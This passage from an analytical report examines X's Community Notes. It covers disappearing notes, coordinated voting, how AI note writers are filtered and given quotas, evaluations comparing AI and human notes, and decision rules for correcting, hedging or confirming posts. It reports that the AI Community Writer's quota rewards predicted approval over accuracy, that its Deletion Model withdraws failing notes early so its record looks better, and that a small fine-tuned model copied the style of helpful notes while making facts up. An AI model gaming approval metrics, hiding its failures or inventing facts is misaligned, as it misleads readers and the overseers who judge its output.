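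In most of the other cases, the note contradicted Grok outright, and the note may well have been right. When Perplexity's model reached a clear judgement, it disagreed with 16% of Grok's "true" verdicts. If 16% of the 9,785 posts were false, and X displayed notes on 7.0% of those too, about 108 of the 152 posts would have been corrected rightly. The other 44 would be about 0.5% of the accurate posts. This estimate is rough, because it relies on Perplexity and assumes that Grok's mistakes had nothing to do with which posts received notes, but it suggests that the real rate could be well below 1.6%.

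Contributors also wrote 2,981 notes saying that posts in the sample were *not* misleading. Raters found these notes helpful more often than notes that called posts misleading (60.6% of ratings, compared with 50.0%), but X displayed none of them because its code excludes such notes before it assigns helpful status, whatever their ratings. Other raters can see them, so they may help raters reject a false correction, but they can't reassure members of the public who doubt an accurate post. A later chapter covers whether X should display them.

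### Notes that disappear

X can stop displaying a note after it has appeared. It keeps updating the note's score for two weeks after someone writes it, then locks the result. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their helpful status and disappeared. This happened more often to notes about health and politics, and to notes on posts by accounts with many followers.

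Showing a note publicly changes who rates it and how. The number of ratings increased by 39.3% when a note appeared. Raters who usually agreed with the note's writer became more favourable, while those who usually disagreed became less so. This split was wider for notes that later disappeared. When the researchers reran the scoring model without the opposing raters' later votes, those notes' scores rose the most.

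Chuai and colleagues conclude that ideology or strategy explains the disappearances better than poor quality does. They rely mainly on earlier studies that found displayed notes to be generally accurate, and didn't check the accuracy of the notes that disappeared. Leaving out people who tend to vote against a note would raise its score even if those people were right.

Some notes would disappear even if every vote were honest. X displays a note when its estimated score passes 0.40, but early estimates are noisy, so some notes pass because their first few raters happened to like them. Their scores then fall as more people vote. X removes a note only once its score is 0.01 below the cut-off, which stops notes from appearing and disappearing with tiny changes in score but doesn't prevent removals after larger drops. Notes can disappear because voters suppressed a correct one or because the system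 withdrew a false one, and the 30.2% includes both.

Organised voting has a clearer motive. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a post about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note was rated helpful in about three hours. The Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it lost its helpful status. Journalists found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another. The appeals don't prove that subscribers' votes changed the note's status, but Laprevotte's simulations suggest that it wouldn't have taken many votes.

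X has since improved its defences. Social Media Today reports that when the system detects coordinated ratings, it now counts them as if they came from one person. That should weaken large campaigns more than small ones, because a campaign that succeeds with a single account produces no coordinated ratings to detect.

### Is agreement the same as accuracy?

The most basic objection to the vote is that people who usually disagree can agree on something false or disagree about something true. Suppose that an accurate note corrects a claim the right would like to believe, so 19 of 20 left-wing raters find it helpful but only 8 of 20 right-wing raters do. In the example's terms, the note scores 0.22, and X doesn't display it. The model would give the same score to a false note with the same ratings.

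Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) write in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. A rater who reads the sources therefore counts no more than one who skims the note, provided both meet the entry requirements. Those requirements reward people for predicting which notes will win broad support, so they test judgement only to the extent that accurate notes win that support.

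The designers wanted notes to do more than win agreement. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of them explains that on a polarising subject like COVID-19, they wanted notes that even people who normally disagree would find helpful. Wojcik and colleagues wanted notes to be broadly acceptable and to inform readers, and they ran surveys to test both.

In the December 2021 survey, Twitter users who saw notes chosen by the new type of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet's claim than users who saw the tweet alone. Notes chosen by the old 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%. In a larger survey the following April, the model's notes reduced agreement by about 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. People in both parties also preferred the model's notes to those chosen by the old rule, and the improvement was larger among Republicans.

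These results show that notes with broad support can persuade people, but they only partly answer the objection. The surveys counted a note as informative if it made people less likely to agree with the tweet. A persuasive false correction of an accurate tweet would pass the same test, and in the European experiments, readers believed wrong corrections about as readily as right ones. Such a case was less likely in the surveys because the designers chose tweets that contributors had already flagged as potentially misleading, but the surveys included no separate check that each note was right.

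The vaccine study by Allen and colleagues supports the designers better, because its reviewers judged the notes regardless of popularity. It suggests that raters from opposing sides can reject most inaccurate notes when one side is likely to notice the other's mistakes. Agreement is a less reliable sign that a note is accurate when neither side knows the facts, as with new footage of an event that few raters attended.

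## How do AI note writers decide when to speak, and with what results?

An AI note writer has to choose which posts to write notes on before any human votes on those notes. On X, how many notes it may submit depends on earlier votes, so it does best by predicting the vote and proposing only notes likely to win it. Miller and colleagues describe how X's own writer, the Community Writer, did this in June 2026.

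### Earning the right to write

A new AI writer must pass three automatic tests on its 50 latest notes before contributors can rate its work. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and a classifier must label at least 98% as free of harassment and abuse. The third test uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claims without giving opinions. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of displayed notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

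None of these tests checks whether a note is true or whether its links support it. A writer whose notes were all like the Boston draft could pass as long as their links worked. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, only five failed the ClaimOpinion test, while 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

After that, the writer's quota depends on its hit rate, which X defines as notes rated helpful minus notes rated not helpful, divided by all notes counted. The last column below shows how many displayed notes, minus rejected ones, a writer would gain each day if it used its whole quota and kept the same hit rate.

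| X's hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Net displayed notes per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 |

Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% allows 20 times the net output, so an AI writer has to be selective to publish a lot. Its quota can't exceed five times its recent daily average, so the quota takes time to grow. If raters reject at least eight of the writer's last ten notes that got a verdict, it may submit only two notes a day.

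Human writers don't face this limit. Among human notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are rated helpful and 9.0% not helpful, which gives a hit rate (helpful minus not helpful) of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day.

Each rejected note cancels out one displayed note in the hit rate, and a note that never gets a verdict lowers the rate if it has enough ratings to count. False posts that the writer ignores aren't counted. The quota therefore penalizes unsuccessful corrections but doesn't directly penalize missed errors.

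### From a feed of posts to a submitted note

AI writers find posts to check in four feeds, which X fills according to how many users have asked for a note. In June, the smallest feed had about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,400. A single indirect sign of doubt, such as a user asking Grok whether a post is true, can put the post in the largest feed. Writers need a good record to access the larger feeds.

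By Miller and colleagues' coverage figures, a post in the smallest feed was about 19 times as likely to have a displayed human note as one in the largest. The median post in the smallest feed was also older, at ten hours compared with three. Waiting for more users to complain raises the base rate, but by ten hours a typical misleading post has already had more than half of its early reposts.

The Community Writer's first filter, the Notable Post Model, estimates whether a post will get a displayed note from anyone. It uses the post's content and popularity, the author's following and the results of earlier notes on the author's posts. Popularity matters because a note needs about ten ratings before X will display it. The filter can therefore discard an obviously false post because too few people have seen it.

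This filter is off in the smallest feed, but in the largest it passes only 17.1% of posts. The largest feed contained 73.4% of all posts with a displayed human note before filtering and 55.8% afterwards. The filter therefore removes 83% of the feed and 24% of the posts in it that have a displayed human note. A post that passes is about four and a half times as likely to have such a note as the average post in the feed.

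That 24% measures missed posts, but it doesn't directly measure harm to readers. Humans had already corrected those posts, and a discarded post can come back in a smaller feed if more users ask about it. But the figure also leaves out false posts on which no human note succeeded, where an AI writer could have added the most.

Two versions of Grok then research each remaining post, and either can decline to write if the post needs no correction or the sources are too weak. X trained one of them, CN Grok, on Community Notes data to write notes people find helpful. Each can produce up to three drafts, and the system keeps the draft with the best ClaimOpinion score.

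The drafts then go through further filters. The Helpfulness Rejector, another specially trained version of Grok, predicts whether raters will approve the note. The Recent Context Rejector compares the note with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures to avoid repeating mistakes. The Screenshot Rejector examines images of the post and the pages the note cites. A note that describes footage as old must cite a source containing exactly the same footage, a test the Boston draft should have failed.

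The table shows how many posts reached each stage between June 2 and June 29. The writer skipped some posts because it had already proposed a note on them.

| Feed | Posts | Passed the first filter | Note drafted | Note submitted | Note displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
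| XXL | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |

The later filters are stricter in the larger feeds, where fewer users have asked for a note. The writer submitted 28.4% of its drafts in the smallest feed and 11.7% in the largest. As a result, X displayed 10.5% of the submitted notes in both feeds. The base-rate formula implies this kind of adjustment. Without it, the writer's success rate in the largest feed would presumably have been much lower, and its quota would have shrunk.

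These later filters stopped about 68,000 drafts in the largest feed alone, and nobody has published how many of those were accurate notes on false posts.

### Withdrawing a note after a few votes

Once a note is open for rating, the Community Writer checks its ratings every 60 seconds. Its Deletion Model predicts the final result from the number of helpful and unhelpful ratings, the reasons raters gave and the raters' usual viewpoints. The Community Writer can delete a note after three or four ratings if the predicted chance of failure is very high. From the fifth rating on, a lower chance is enough.

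Deleting weak notes saves volunteers' time, which is scarce. More than half of the notes without a verdict in June had fewer than ten ratings. But a note that divides raters can still succeed with later votes, unless the Deletion Model has already withdrawn it.

Deletion also makes the writer's record look better, because a note it withdraws early never gets the status "not helpful". Miller and colleagues acknowledge this and count deleted notes with rejected ones as low-quality outcomes. Anyone who compares AI and human writers only by their rate of rejected notes will miss many of the AI's failures.

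### What the Community Writer achieved

In June, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, and used 22% of all ratings. Its notes were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to be displayed as everyone else's, and it got nearly four times as many displayed notes per rating, partly by deleting notes before they collected many ratings. Its notes received 55% of all views of displayed notes, because they tended to appear sooner.

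Writing in *Briefing*, DiResta and two colleagues (2026) are less impressed by the notes themselves. When deleted notes are included, raters found about 9% of the notes from X's six accounts helpful, which is similar to the rate for other leading AI writers and worse than the rate for some of the most prolific humans. X's main advantages are scale and access. It can afford to draft notes on tens of thousands of posts, and it can search X with Grok for free, while an outsider has to pay. Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and follows the same quotas as other AI writers, but their costs could still differ greatly.

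The six accounts submitted notes on about 40,000 posts in 28 days, or roughly 240 per account per day if they shared the work equally. The quota rule allows that many only at a hit rate of about 16%, so their 9% success rate seems too low. The two rates probably differ because the 14-day hit rate leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict, so a writer's official hit rate can be much higher than the share of its notes that readers see.

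These notes probably reduced the number of missed errors, since the number of notes displayed per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as additional to human work, but their figure and DiResta's suggest it also replaced some. If the number of displayed notes rose to 1.86 times its old level and X's accounts wrote 55% of them, everyone else wrote at most 0.84 times the old total, so human-written displayed notes fell by at least 16%. The two figures cover slightly different weeks, and we can't tell whether people wrote fewer notes because an AI had already written one.

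### Why independent evaluations disagree

The R Street Institute compared 31,464 AI notes with 392,451 human ones and found that AI notes did better on every measure. The last row of the table shows hit rates calculated with X's formula for all the notes.

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed, out of all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated not helpful, out of all notes | 2.3% | 4.1% |
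| Displayed, out of notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| X's hit rate, out of all notes | 15.7% | 4.8% |

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. Raters rejected 1.1% of the AI notes and 4.1% of the human ones.

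Much of the contradiction arises because the studies covered different posts. R Street counted every human note on the platform, including many about cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers seldom write about. It also counted human notes saying that a post was not misleading, which X never displays. These made up 17.6% of human notes, and without them the human success rate rises from 8.9% to 10.9%. The human notes in Li and Bakker's sample were all on posts that users had flagged and an AI had judged worth correcting, so it makes sense that they did better than the average human note.

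The AI notes also had less time to collect votes. Li and Bakker's writer had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas a human can write immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51. In the previous chapter's simplified example, a note with 90% approval needed 36 ratings to reach the cut-off, so a typical AI note would have fallen short even with that level of approval. Only about half of the posts had both kinds of note, though, and posts that no human corrected may have attracted fewer raters anyway.

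To compare AI and human notes more fairly, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21, slightly higher than the human notes' 0.18. They also reached the display cut-off more often, but that difference was not significant. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties, 15.8% favoured the AI note and 13.2% favoured the human note.

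The advantage also depended on who was rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only 0.01 higher. A writer needs approval from both sides, so higher scores from one side help it less than the average suggests.

R Street's figure of 88.8% is the share rated helpful among AI notes that had a verdict, but only 20% of AI notes had one. R Street applied this success rate to 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings, and projected that 6,193 of them would appear if people rated them. That seems much too optimistic. R Street classified the other 15,459 AI notes without a verdict as blocked because their support came mainly from one side. If we count those as unsuccessful, only 26% of the AI notes with enough ratings appeared. At that rate, about 1,800 of the 7,040 notes would appear.

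In both studies, the AI writers' most characteristic weakness was writing notes that weren't needed, which are false corrections even when they are accurate. In R Street's data, raters said the note wasn't needed in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly identified the origin of a meme in a post that was only making a joke. Another fact-checked a clip that was obviously entertainment.

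Developers have tried to make their systems stay silent in such cases. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Young describes adding much stricter filters after an early version produced "far too many mediocre/bad notes". Li and Bakker's AI note writer skipped 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to see them as misleading, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. Raters still marked its notes "not needed" more often than they did human notes on the same posts.

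### Approval is not the same as truth

Neither evaluation measured how often the notes were true. Raters in both studies praised the AI notes' sources and neutral language but didn't find the notes clearly more accurate than human ones. In R Street's data, raters gave "incorrect" as a reason for 31.9% of negative ratings of AI notes and 31.6% of negative ratings of human notes. Li and Bakker found that AI notes cited somewhat more credible websites, but a credible source doesn't always support the claim it is cited for.

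Most of the Community Writer's thresholds are based on predicted approval. Suppose it is 95% sure that a post about vote counting is false, but a note on it has only a 2% chance of winning approval from both sides. It is only 70% sure that a post about a celebrity is false, but a note there has a 30% chance of approval. If a false correction is four times as bad as a missed error, an annotator should correct the first post and leave the second alone. A writer that wants to keep its approval rate at 20% should skip the first post and write a note on the second.

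Readers lose little if the AI skips the first post, as long as the vote works this way, because the vote would almost always have kept them from seeing the note. But correcting the second post can mislead readers, and the quota rewards the note if it is popular.

DiResta ran into the first problem while building an AI writer for the midterm elections. Her bot looks for requests for notes about US elections and uses several models to select posts, draft notes and check them. She approves each note before it is submitted. Evidence was hard to find because many state and local government websites block automated access, so the bot often had to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeated what an official had already published.

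Good evidence was also not enough to get a note shown. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a false claim spread that Spencer Pratt, a candidate popular with conservatives, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. The claim came from a screenshot of the Associated Press website, taken while the site was updating its figures. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed the allegations of fraud. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) counted about fifty notes written to correct the claim, none of which appeared.

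An AI writer that learns from such results may start to avoid similar posts. The Notable Post Model treats a post without a displayed note as not worth pursuing, whether the post was true or raters couldn't agree. The Helpfulness Rejector and the Deletion Model also learn from raters' decisions. All three would count an accurate note about the Los Angeles vote as a failure.

Coverage of political falsehoods is poor. EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found notes on only 13 of the posts it reviewed that spread false midterm claims. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found that about half of the notes in a sample of roughly 27,000 posts were about soft news, such as culture and lifestyle. But these findings don't show that AI writers have made the problem worse. In R Street's data, X displayed 15.8% of AI notes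 about politics and only 5.7% of human ones. AI writers may be better at phrasing corrections that both sides accept, or they may choose political posts that are easier to agree on.

The opposite error, a popular note that is wrong, is harder to detect. Before the programme started, X's own researchers warned that human raters might find "persuasive but inaccurate notes" helpful, according to *Everything that could go wrong with X’s new AI-written community notes*.

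Training can add false corrections because it changes the notes themselves, while a filter only removes notes and so can't add any unless the writer uses its larger quota to cover more posts. Suppose a writer produces 100 wrong drafts, and raters would approve half of the ten most persuasive and 5% of the other 90. Nine or ten would reach readers. A filter that predicts how raters will vote might block the other 90, so that only five got through. If training instead made 50 of the 100 drafts as persuasive as the top ten, 27 or 28 would reach readers. Training would also have to cut the number of wrong drafts by about two-thirds to bring that back to nine or ten.

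It might well do so, since notes that won approval in the past were mostly accurate and CN Grok's training is also meant to improve its research. But a small experiment suggests this isn't guaranteed. In *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers*, Mahadevan trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 3,237 notes that raters had found helpful. It learned to write a direct correction with a link at the end, but not to base its claims on evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the notes and gave the small model's an average of 0.82 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 2.94 for its own. Even when the small model received good evidence, it partly copied it and partly made things up. CN Grok is much more capable and can search for sources, so these scores don't measure its accuracy, but they do show that a model can learn the style of a helpful note without the accuracy.

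Mahadevan's own bot uses a much stricter threshold. He tested it on 332 political posts that already had notes displayed on them. It wrote notes on six and skipped the other 326, mostly because they were outside the subjects it covers. The six notes scored higher than unfiltered ones, but that may be because the bot chose easier posts. A detection rate of 1.8% is tolerable for one specialist bot among many writers, but it would be useless for a system that produces half of the corrections on a platform.

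X says people remain in control. Miller and colleagues call human contributors "the core and ultimate authority" of the programme, since users' requests fill the feeds and volunteers' votes decide which notes appear. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told Indicator that people "clearly value" AI notes, citing the growing number on display. That growth is weaker evidence of this than it may seem, because the number also rises when X's AI writer submits more notes.

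The votes protect against notes that people can see are wrong. Raters help decide which proposed notes appear, but they have no authority over what the AI proposes. DiResta and her co-authors argue that X has taken back much of the power it had given to users, since its own accounts now write most displayed notes. Raters can't approve a draft that the filters have blocked or a note that the Deletion Model has withdrawn. They can still write one themselves, and in June, 30% of posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal. Dozens of people wrote their own notes on the Los Angeles vote count, but readers never saw them.

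## What can an annotator do besides correct or stay silent?

An annotator may have too little evidence to correct a post but too much to ignore it. It can then ask the author for a source, send the post to a human reviewer or wait. Machine learning researchers call this a *reject option*, because the system declines to classify the case. The standard rule for when to use it is Chow's rule, from 1970.

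### Two thresholds instead of one

Suppose the third action costs a fixed amount *r*, whether the post is false or accurate. In the earlier notation, correcting costs (1 − *p*) × C_F on average, and staying silent costs *p* × C_M. The third action is cheaper than silence when *p* is above *r*/C_M, and cheaper than correcting when *p* is below 1 − *r*/C_F. The annotator should therefore use it when

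*r*/C_M < *p* < 1 − *r*/C_F.

If a false correction has a loss of 4, a missed error 1 and checking first 0.3, the annotator should stay silent when the probability that a post is wrong is below 30%, correct it above 92.5%, and check in between. Without the option to check, the annotator would correct every post above 80%. But at 90%, correcting has an expected loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so checking first is better.

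The band between the thresholds narrows as *r* rises and vanishes when *r* reaches C_F × C_M/(C_F + C_M), which is 0.8 here. At a probability of 80%, correcting and staying silent both have an expected loss of 0.8, and at any other probability one of them has a lower loss. A third action with an expected loss of 0.8 or more therefore can't improve on both. The value of *r* has to include the loss from whatever still goes wrong afterwards. If a reviewer's time adds 0.1 and the reviewer's mistakes add another 0.2 on average, *r* is 0.3.

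The table applies these costs to the second chapter's example annotator, in the feed where 5% of 100,000 posts are false.

| | Correct or stay silent | With a third action |
|---|---|---|
| Right corrections | 610 | 210 |
| False corrections | 74 | 9 |
| Third action on false posts | – | 2,193 |
| Third action on accurate posts | – | 1,915 |
| False posts left alone | 4,390 | 2,597 |
| Total cost | 4,686 | 3,866 |

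The third action raises the share of harm that the annotator removes from 6% to 23%, measured against the 5,000 units of harm that would occur if it never acted. But the annotator uses this action about 19 times as often as it corrects anyone, and almost half of those posts are accurate. The action therefore has to take little effort and be tolerable to honest authors.

The third action rarely carries the same loss for accurate and false posts. *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2008) gives thresholds that allow for unequal losses. If the action's loss is *r*_A on an accurate post and *r*_F on a false one, the annotator should stay silent when the probability that the post is false is below *r*_A/(C_M − *r*_F + *r*_A), and correct when it is above (C_F − *r*_A)/(C_F − *r*_A + *r*_F).

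Suppose a private question to the author does 0.05 units of harm if the post is accurate and 0.6 if it is false, since readers go on believing the post in the meantime. A public request for a source does 0.5 units of harm if the post is accurate, because it embarrasses an honest author, but only 0.2 if it is false. An annotator with both options should ask privately when the probability that the post is false is between 11% and 53%, ask publicly when it is between 53% and 95%, and correct the post when it is above 95%.

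An annotator that uses two thresholds doesn't need to be well calibrated everywhere. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the upper threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. Developers who can check only a few posts should therefore check those near the two thresholds. If they can't agree on how bad each outcome is, they can limit how often the system may abstain, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes.

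A confidence score won't catch every post that needs a third action. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish cases where the evidence is ambiguous from cases unlike anything in the training data. A model can be confidently wrong about the unfamiliar cases. Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, proves a related limit: if safe and dangerous cases look identical to the system that decides when to hold back, it will act on both equally often. An annotator that reads only the text of posts can't tell whether a video is misdated, however carefully its designers set the thresholds. A crude separate rule, such as sending every post with news footage to a human, could do better.

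### Hedged verdicts

The easiest third action is to publish a verdict of "unsure". But in an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, people believed false headlines more when ChatGPT was unsure about them. If that holds generally, hedging on a false post is worse than silence (*r*_F is greater than C_M), and under the formula hedging could be the best choice only if it did some good on accurate posts.

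Other hedges have the opposite effect on readers. In *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*, Park, Park and colleagues (2021) tested the labels "Mixed Evidence", "Divided Evidence" and "Lack of Evidence". They found that people can take "Lack of Evidence" to mean that a claim is false, which they attribute to a tendency to avoid risk and uncertainty. Such a label could act as a mild false correction on an accurate post about something that happened an hour ago.

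The two results are compatible. ChatGPT often called a claim possible before saying it had no information, while a fact-checker's label looks like the result of an investigation that found nothing. An annotator that has to hedge should probably report what it checked and what would settle the question, so readers don't have to guess whether it considers the claim more likely true or false.

Telling readers to check for themselves can also mislead them. In the first of the experiments in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, searching online made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate false or misleading news as true, and 7.2 points more likely to rate true news as true. So searching mostly made people more inclined to believe what they had read, and hardly improved their ability to tell true from false. A link to one good source is probably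 more useful than advice to search.

### Context without a verdict

An annotator could add a relevant fact, such as where an image came from, and leave the judgement to readers. But readers seem to treat such facts as verdicts. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, labels identifying images as AI-generated made participants better at rejecting false claims but less likely to accept true ones, even though a true claim can have an AI-generated illustration. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar effect for text, using a disclaimer at the bottom of articles that stated only that ChatGPT had generated them.

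A context label on an accurate post therefore works like a weak flag. It may still be better than a flag, because readers can see the objection. In the experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues, readers trusted Community Notes more than flags without explanations. But those notes explained why posts were misleading, so the experiment is evidence for giving reasons but not for withholding the verdict.

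Added context can also be wrong. The draft note about the Boston protest gave little more than a date and a place for some footage, and the date was wrong by eight years. An annotator should require strong evidence before adding a fact, even if it stays neutral about the post.

### Wording and tone

In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021) tested whether gentler corrections work better on the people who receive them. They showed Americans up to 28 published headlines, half of them false, and asked which ones they would share. The 1,589 people who chose a false one then saw a public comment disputing it, with a link to Snopes. Half of the comments were blunt ("it's definitely not true") and half were hedged ("it might not be true"). The researchers also varied the explanation, with some comments mentioning only that Snopes rated the headline false and others adding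 that the website behind it made up stories on purpose.

Participants found the hedged comments more polite and less aggressive, and thought slightly better of the commenter. But hedging had no clear effect on whether they would reply, how far their replies accepted the correction or how much they changed their minds. The longer explanation made no clear difference either, and participants didn't find it more informative. On average, they said the comments had made them think the article somewhat less accurate.

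The researchers warn that their estimates are too imprecise to show that style has no effect. The study also tested only one hedged wording, and participants knew the commenter was fictional. Still, the result suggests that politeness makes a correction only slightly less persuasive, if at all, so an annotator has no good reason to be rude.

Politeness could also lower the threshold a little if it makes a false correction less hurtful. In the earlier example with an audience of 100, halving the harm to the author would lower the threshold from 92% to 86%. But everyone in the experiment had shared something false, so the experiment didn't measure how much politeness helps a person who was right.

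A hedged correction may need almost as much evidence as a blunt one. If "it might not be true" changes people's minds about as much as "it's definitely not true", it will also mislead them about as much when the post is accurate.

People may engage more with a post that confirms the truth than with one that calls a claim false. Aruguete, Batista and colleagues (2024), in *Framing fact-checks as a “confirmation” increases engagement with corrections of misinformation*, showed 9,512 people in four Latin American countries a post about a COVID-19 vaccine. One version confirmed that the vaccine was effective against the Omicron variant, and the other said the claim that it was not effective was false. In Argentina, 37% of people said they would like, share or comment on the confirmation, compared with 19% for the refutation. The gaps in Brazil, Chile and Colombia were 13 to 15 percentage points.

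Most of the difference came from likes, and willingness to share rose significantly only in Argentina. The refutation also contained an awkward double negative, which may have put people off. But an annotator can easily test affirmative wording in its own notes by writing "this photograph shows Gaza City last week" instead of "it is false that this photograph shows Yemen".

### Confirming posts that readers doubt

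An annotator can also confirm claims that are true. When users questioned posts, Grok rated about half of them true, so an annotator that only corrects can't help many readers who have doubts. In an experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the average belief rating for a true claim was 4.31 among people who had seen the claim and 5.73 among those who also saw a fact-check confirming it.

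Confirming that a post is true may have a lasting benefit. Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, showed people in the United States, France and South Africa true and false posts about the 2024 Olympics, each followed by a fact-check. About three weeks later, ratings of the true statements had improved from 3.13 to 2.20 on a six-point scale where 1 means very accurate, while new true statements averaged 3.40. False statements that people had already seen debunked averaged 3.86 and new false ones 3.79, so the debunking had no detectable lasting effect on average. Carey and colleagues, in *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions*, also found that the gains from correcting false beliefs disappeared within weeks.

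The figures for true statements probably overstate the effect of the fact-checks. The Games took place between the two surveys, so the news may have confirmed some of the statements, and no group rated the same statements both times without fact-checks. The effect of a confirmation also depends on its source. In the Chinese experiment reported in *Authority reliance vs. deliberative assessment in processing online rumors*, participants judged true information correctly 37% of the time without a fact-checker's label, 45% with a label from Jiupai News and 62% with one from the much more authoritative *People's Daily*. An AI annotator might be closer to Jiupai News.

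Confirmations are rare. Wack and Warren calculated that 8% of about 118,000 claims checked by 39 professional organisations received a "true" verdict. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, was an exception at 73.7%. X's documentation mentions a plan to let notes that defend a post earn "helpful" status, but X hasn't done so. For some months from March 2022, it gave these notes no status because raters often said the posts didn't need a note. That is a fair complaint about posts nobody doubts, but it doesn't apply to posts that people have asked Grok to check.

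Confirming a post needs its own threshold. Let *B* be the benefit of confirming an accurate post and *E* the extra harm of endorsing a false one instead of staying silent. Confirming is better than silence when *p* × *E* < (1 − *p*) × *B*, or *p* < *B*/(*B* + *E*). If *E* is nine times *B*, the annotator should confirm only posts with less than a 10% chance of being false. With the values used earlier, it would confirm below 10%, stay silent from 10% to 30%, take the third action from 30% to 92.5% and correct above that. When nobody doubts a post, *B* is close to zero, so the annotator should stay silent.

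Grok's "true" verdicts wouldn't meet this standard as a group. Perplexity disagreed with about 16% of those it could assess, so 100 "true" verdicts would do 84 units of good and 144 units of harm.

Here *p* has to be the chance that a post misleads in any way, not just that its central claim is false. Ted Cruz's video from Los Angeles showed real events, but a "genuine footage" badge would have made people more likely to believe the post's suggestion that the video was new. An annotator should therefore state exactly what it is confirming, including the date if the date matters. Wack and Warren want platforms to test whether confirmations increase belief in accurate claims without also increasing belief in content that misleads in context. X should run that test before it displays these notes widely, and it could use the thousands that volunteers have already written.

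### Taking a correction back

A mistaken correction does less harm if the annotator withdraws it and readers notice. The closest evidence comes from journalism. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed containing a story from the broadcaster CBC about a Canadian who had supposedly become an executioner for the Islamic State. Participants then saw a second feed with a retraction from the CBC, a tweet from someone else questioning the story, both or neither.

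| Second feed | Improvement in accuracy of belief (four-point scale) | Change in trust in the CBC (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Outside criticism | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then criticism | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Criticism, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction reduced the share of people who believed the claim from 63% to 19%, while outside criticism reduced it only to 53%. Part of that gap comes from wording, since the CBC admitted that its reporting fell short and the critic only raised questions. But the gap still suggests that an annotator should openly retract a bad note instead of leaving other users to argue with it. Trust in the CBC fell only slightly, and outside criticism caused some of that drop even when the CBC admitted nothing. However, retracting before the critic spoke up didn't protect the CBC's reputation, so an owner who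 cares more about reputation than about readers' beliefs still has a reason to keep quiet.

Everyone assigned to a retraction in the experiment had it in their feed, which is unusual. Before the experiment, the researchers asked 253 other people about the real case behind it, the *New York Times* podcast *Caliphate*. Only six could identify the *Times* as having made a high-profile retraction and pick out its subject. A platform could reach earlier readers much better than a newspaper can, because it records which accounts loaded the note and could notify them. X simply removes a note that loses its helpful status, which doesn't inform the people who already read it. X's Deletion Model doesn't solve this problem, because it withdraws drafts that most readers never saw.

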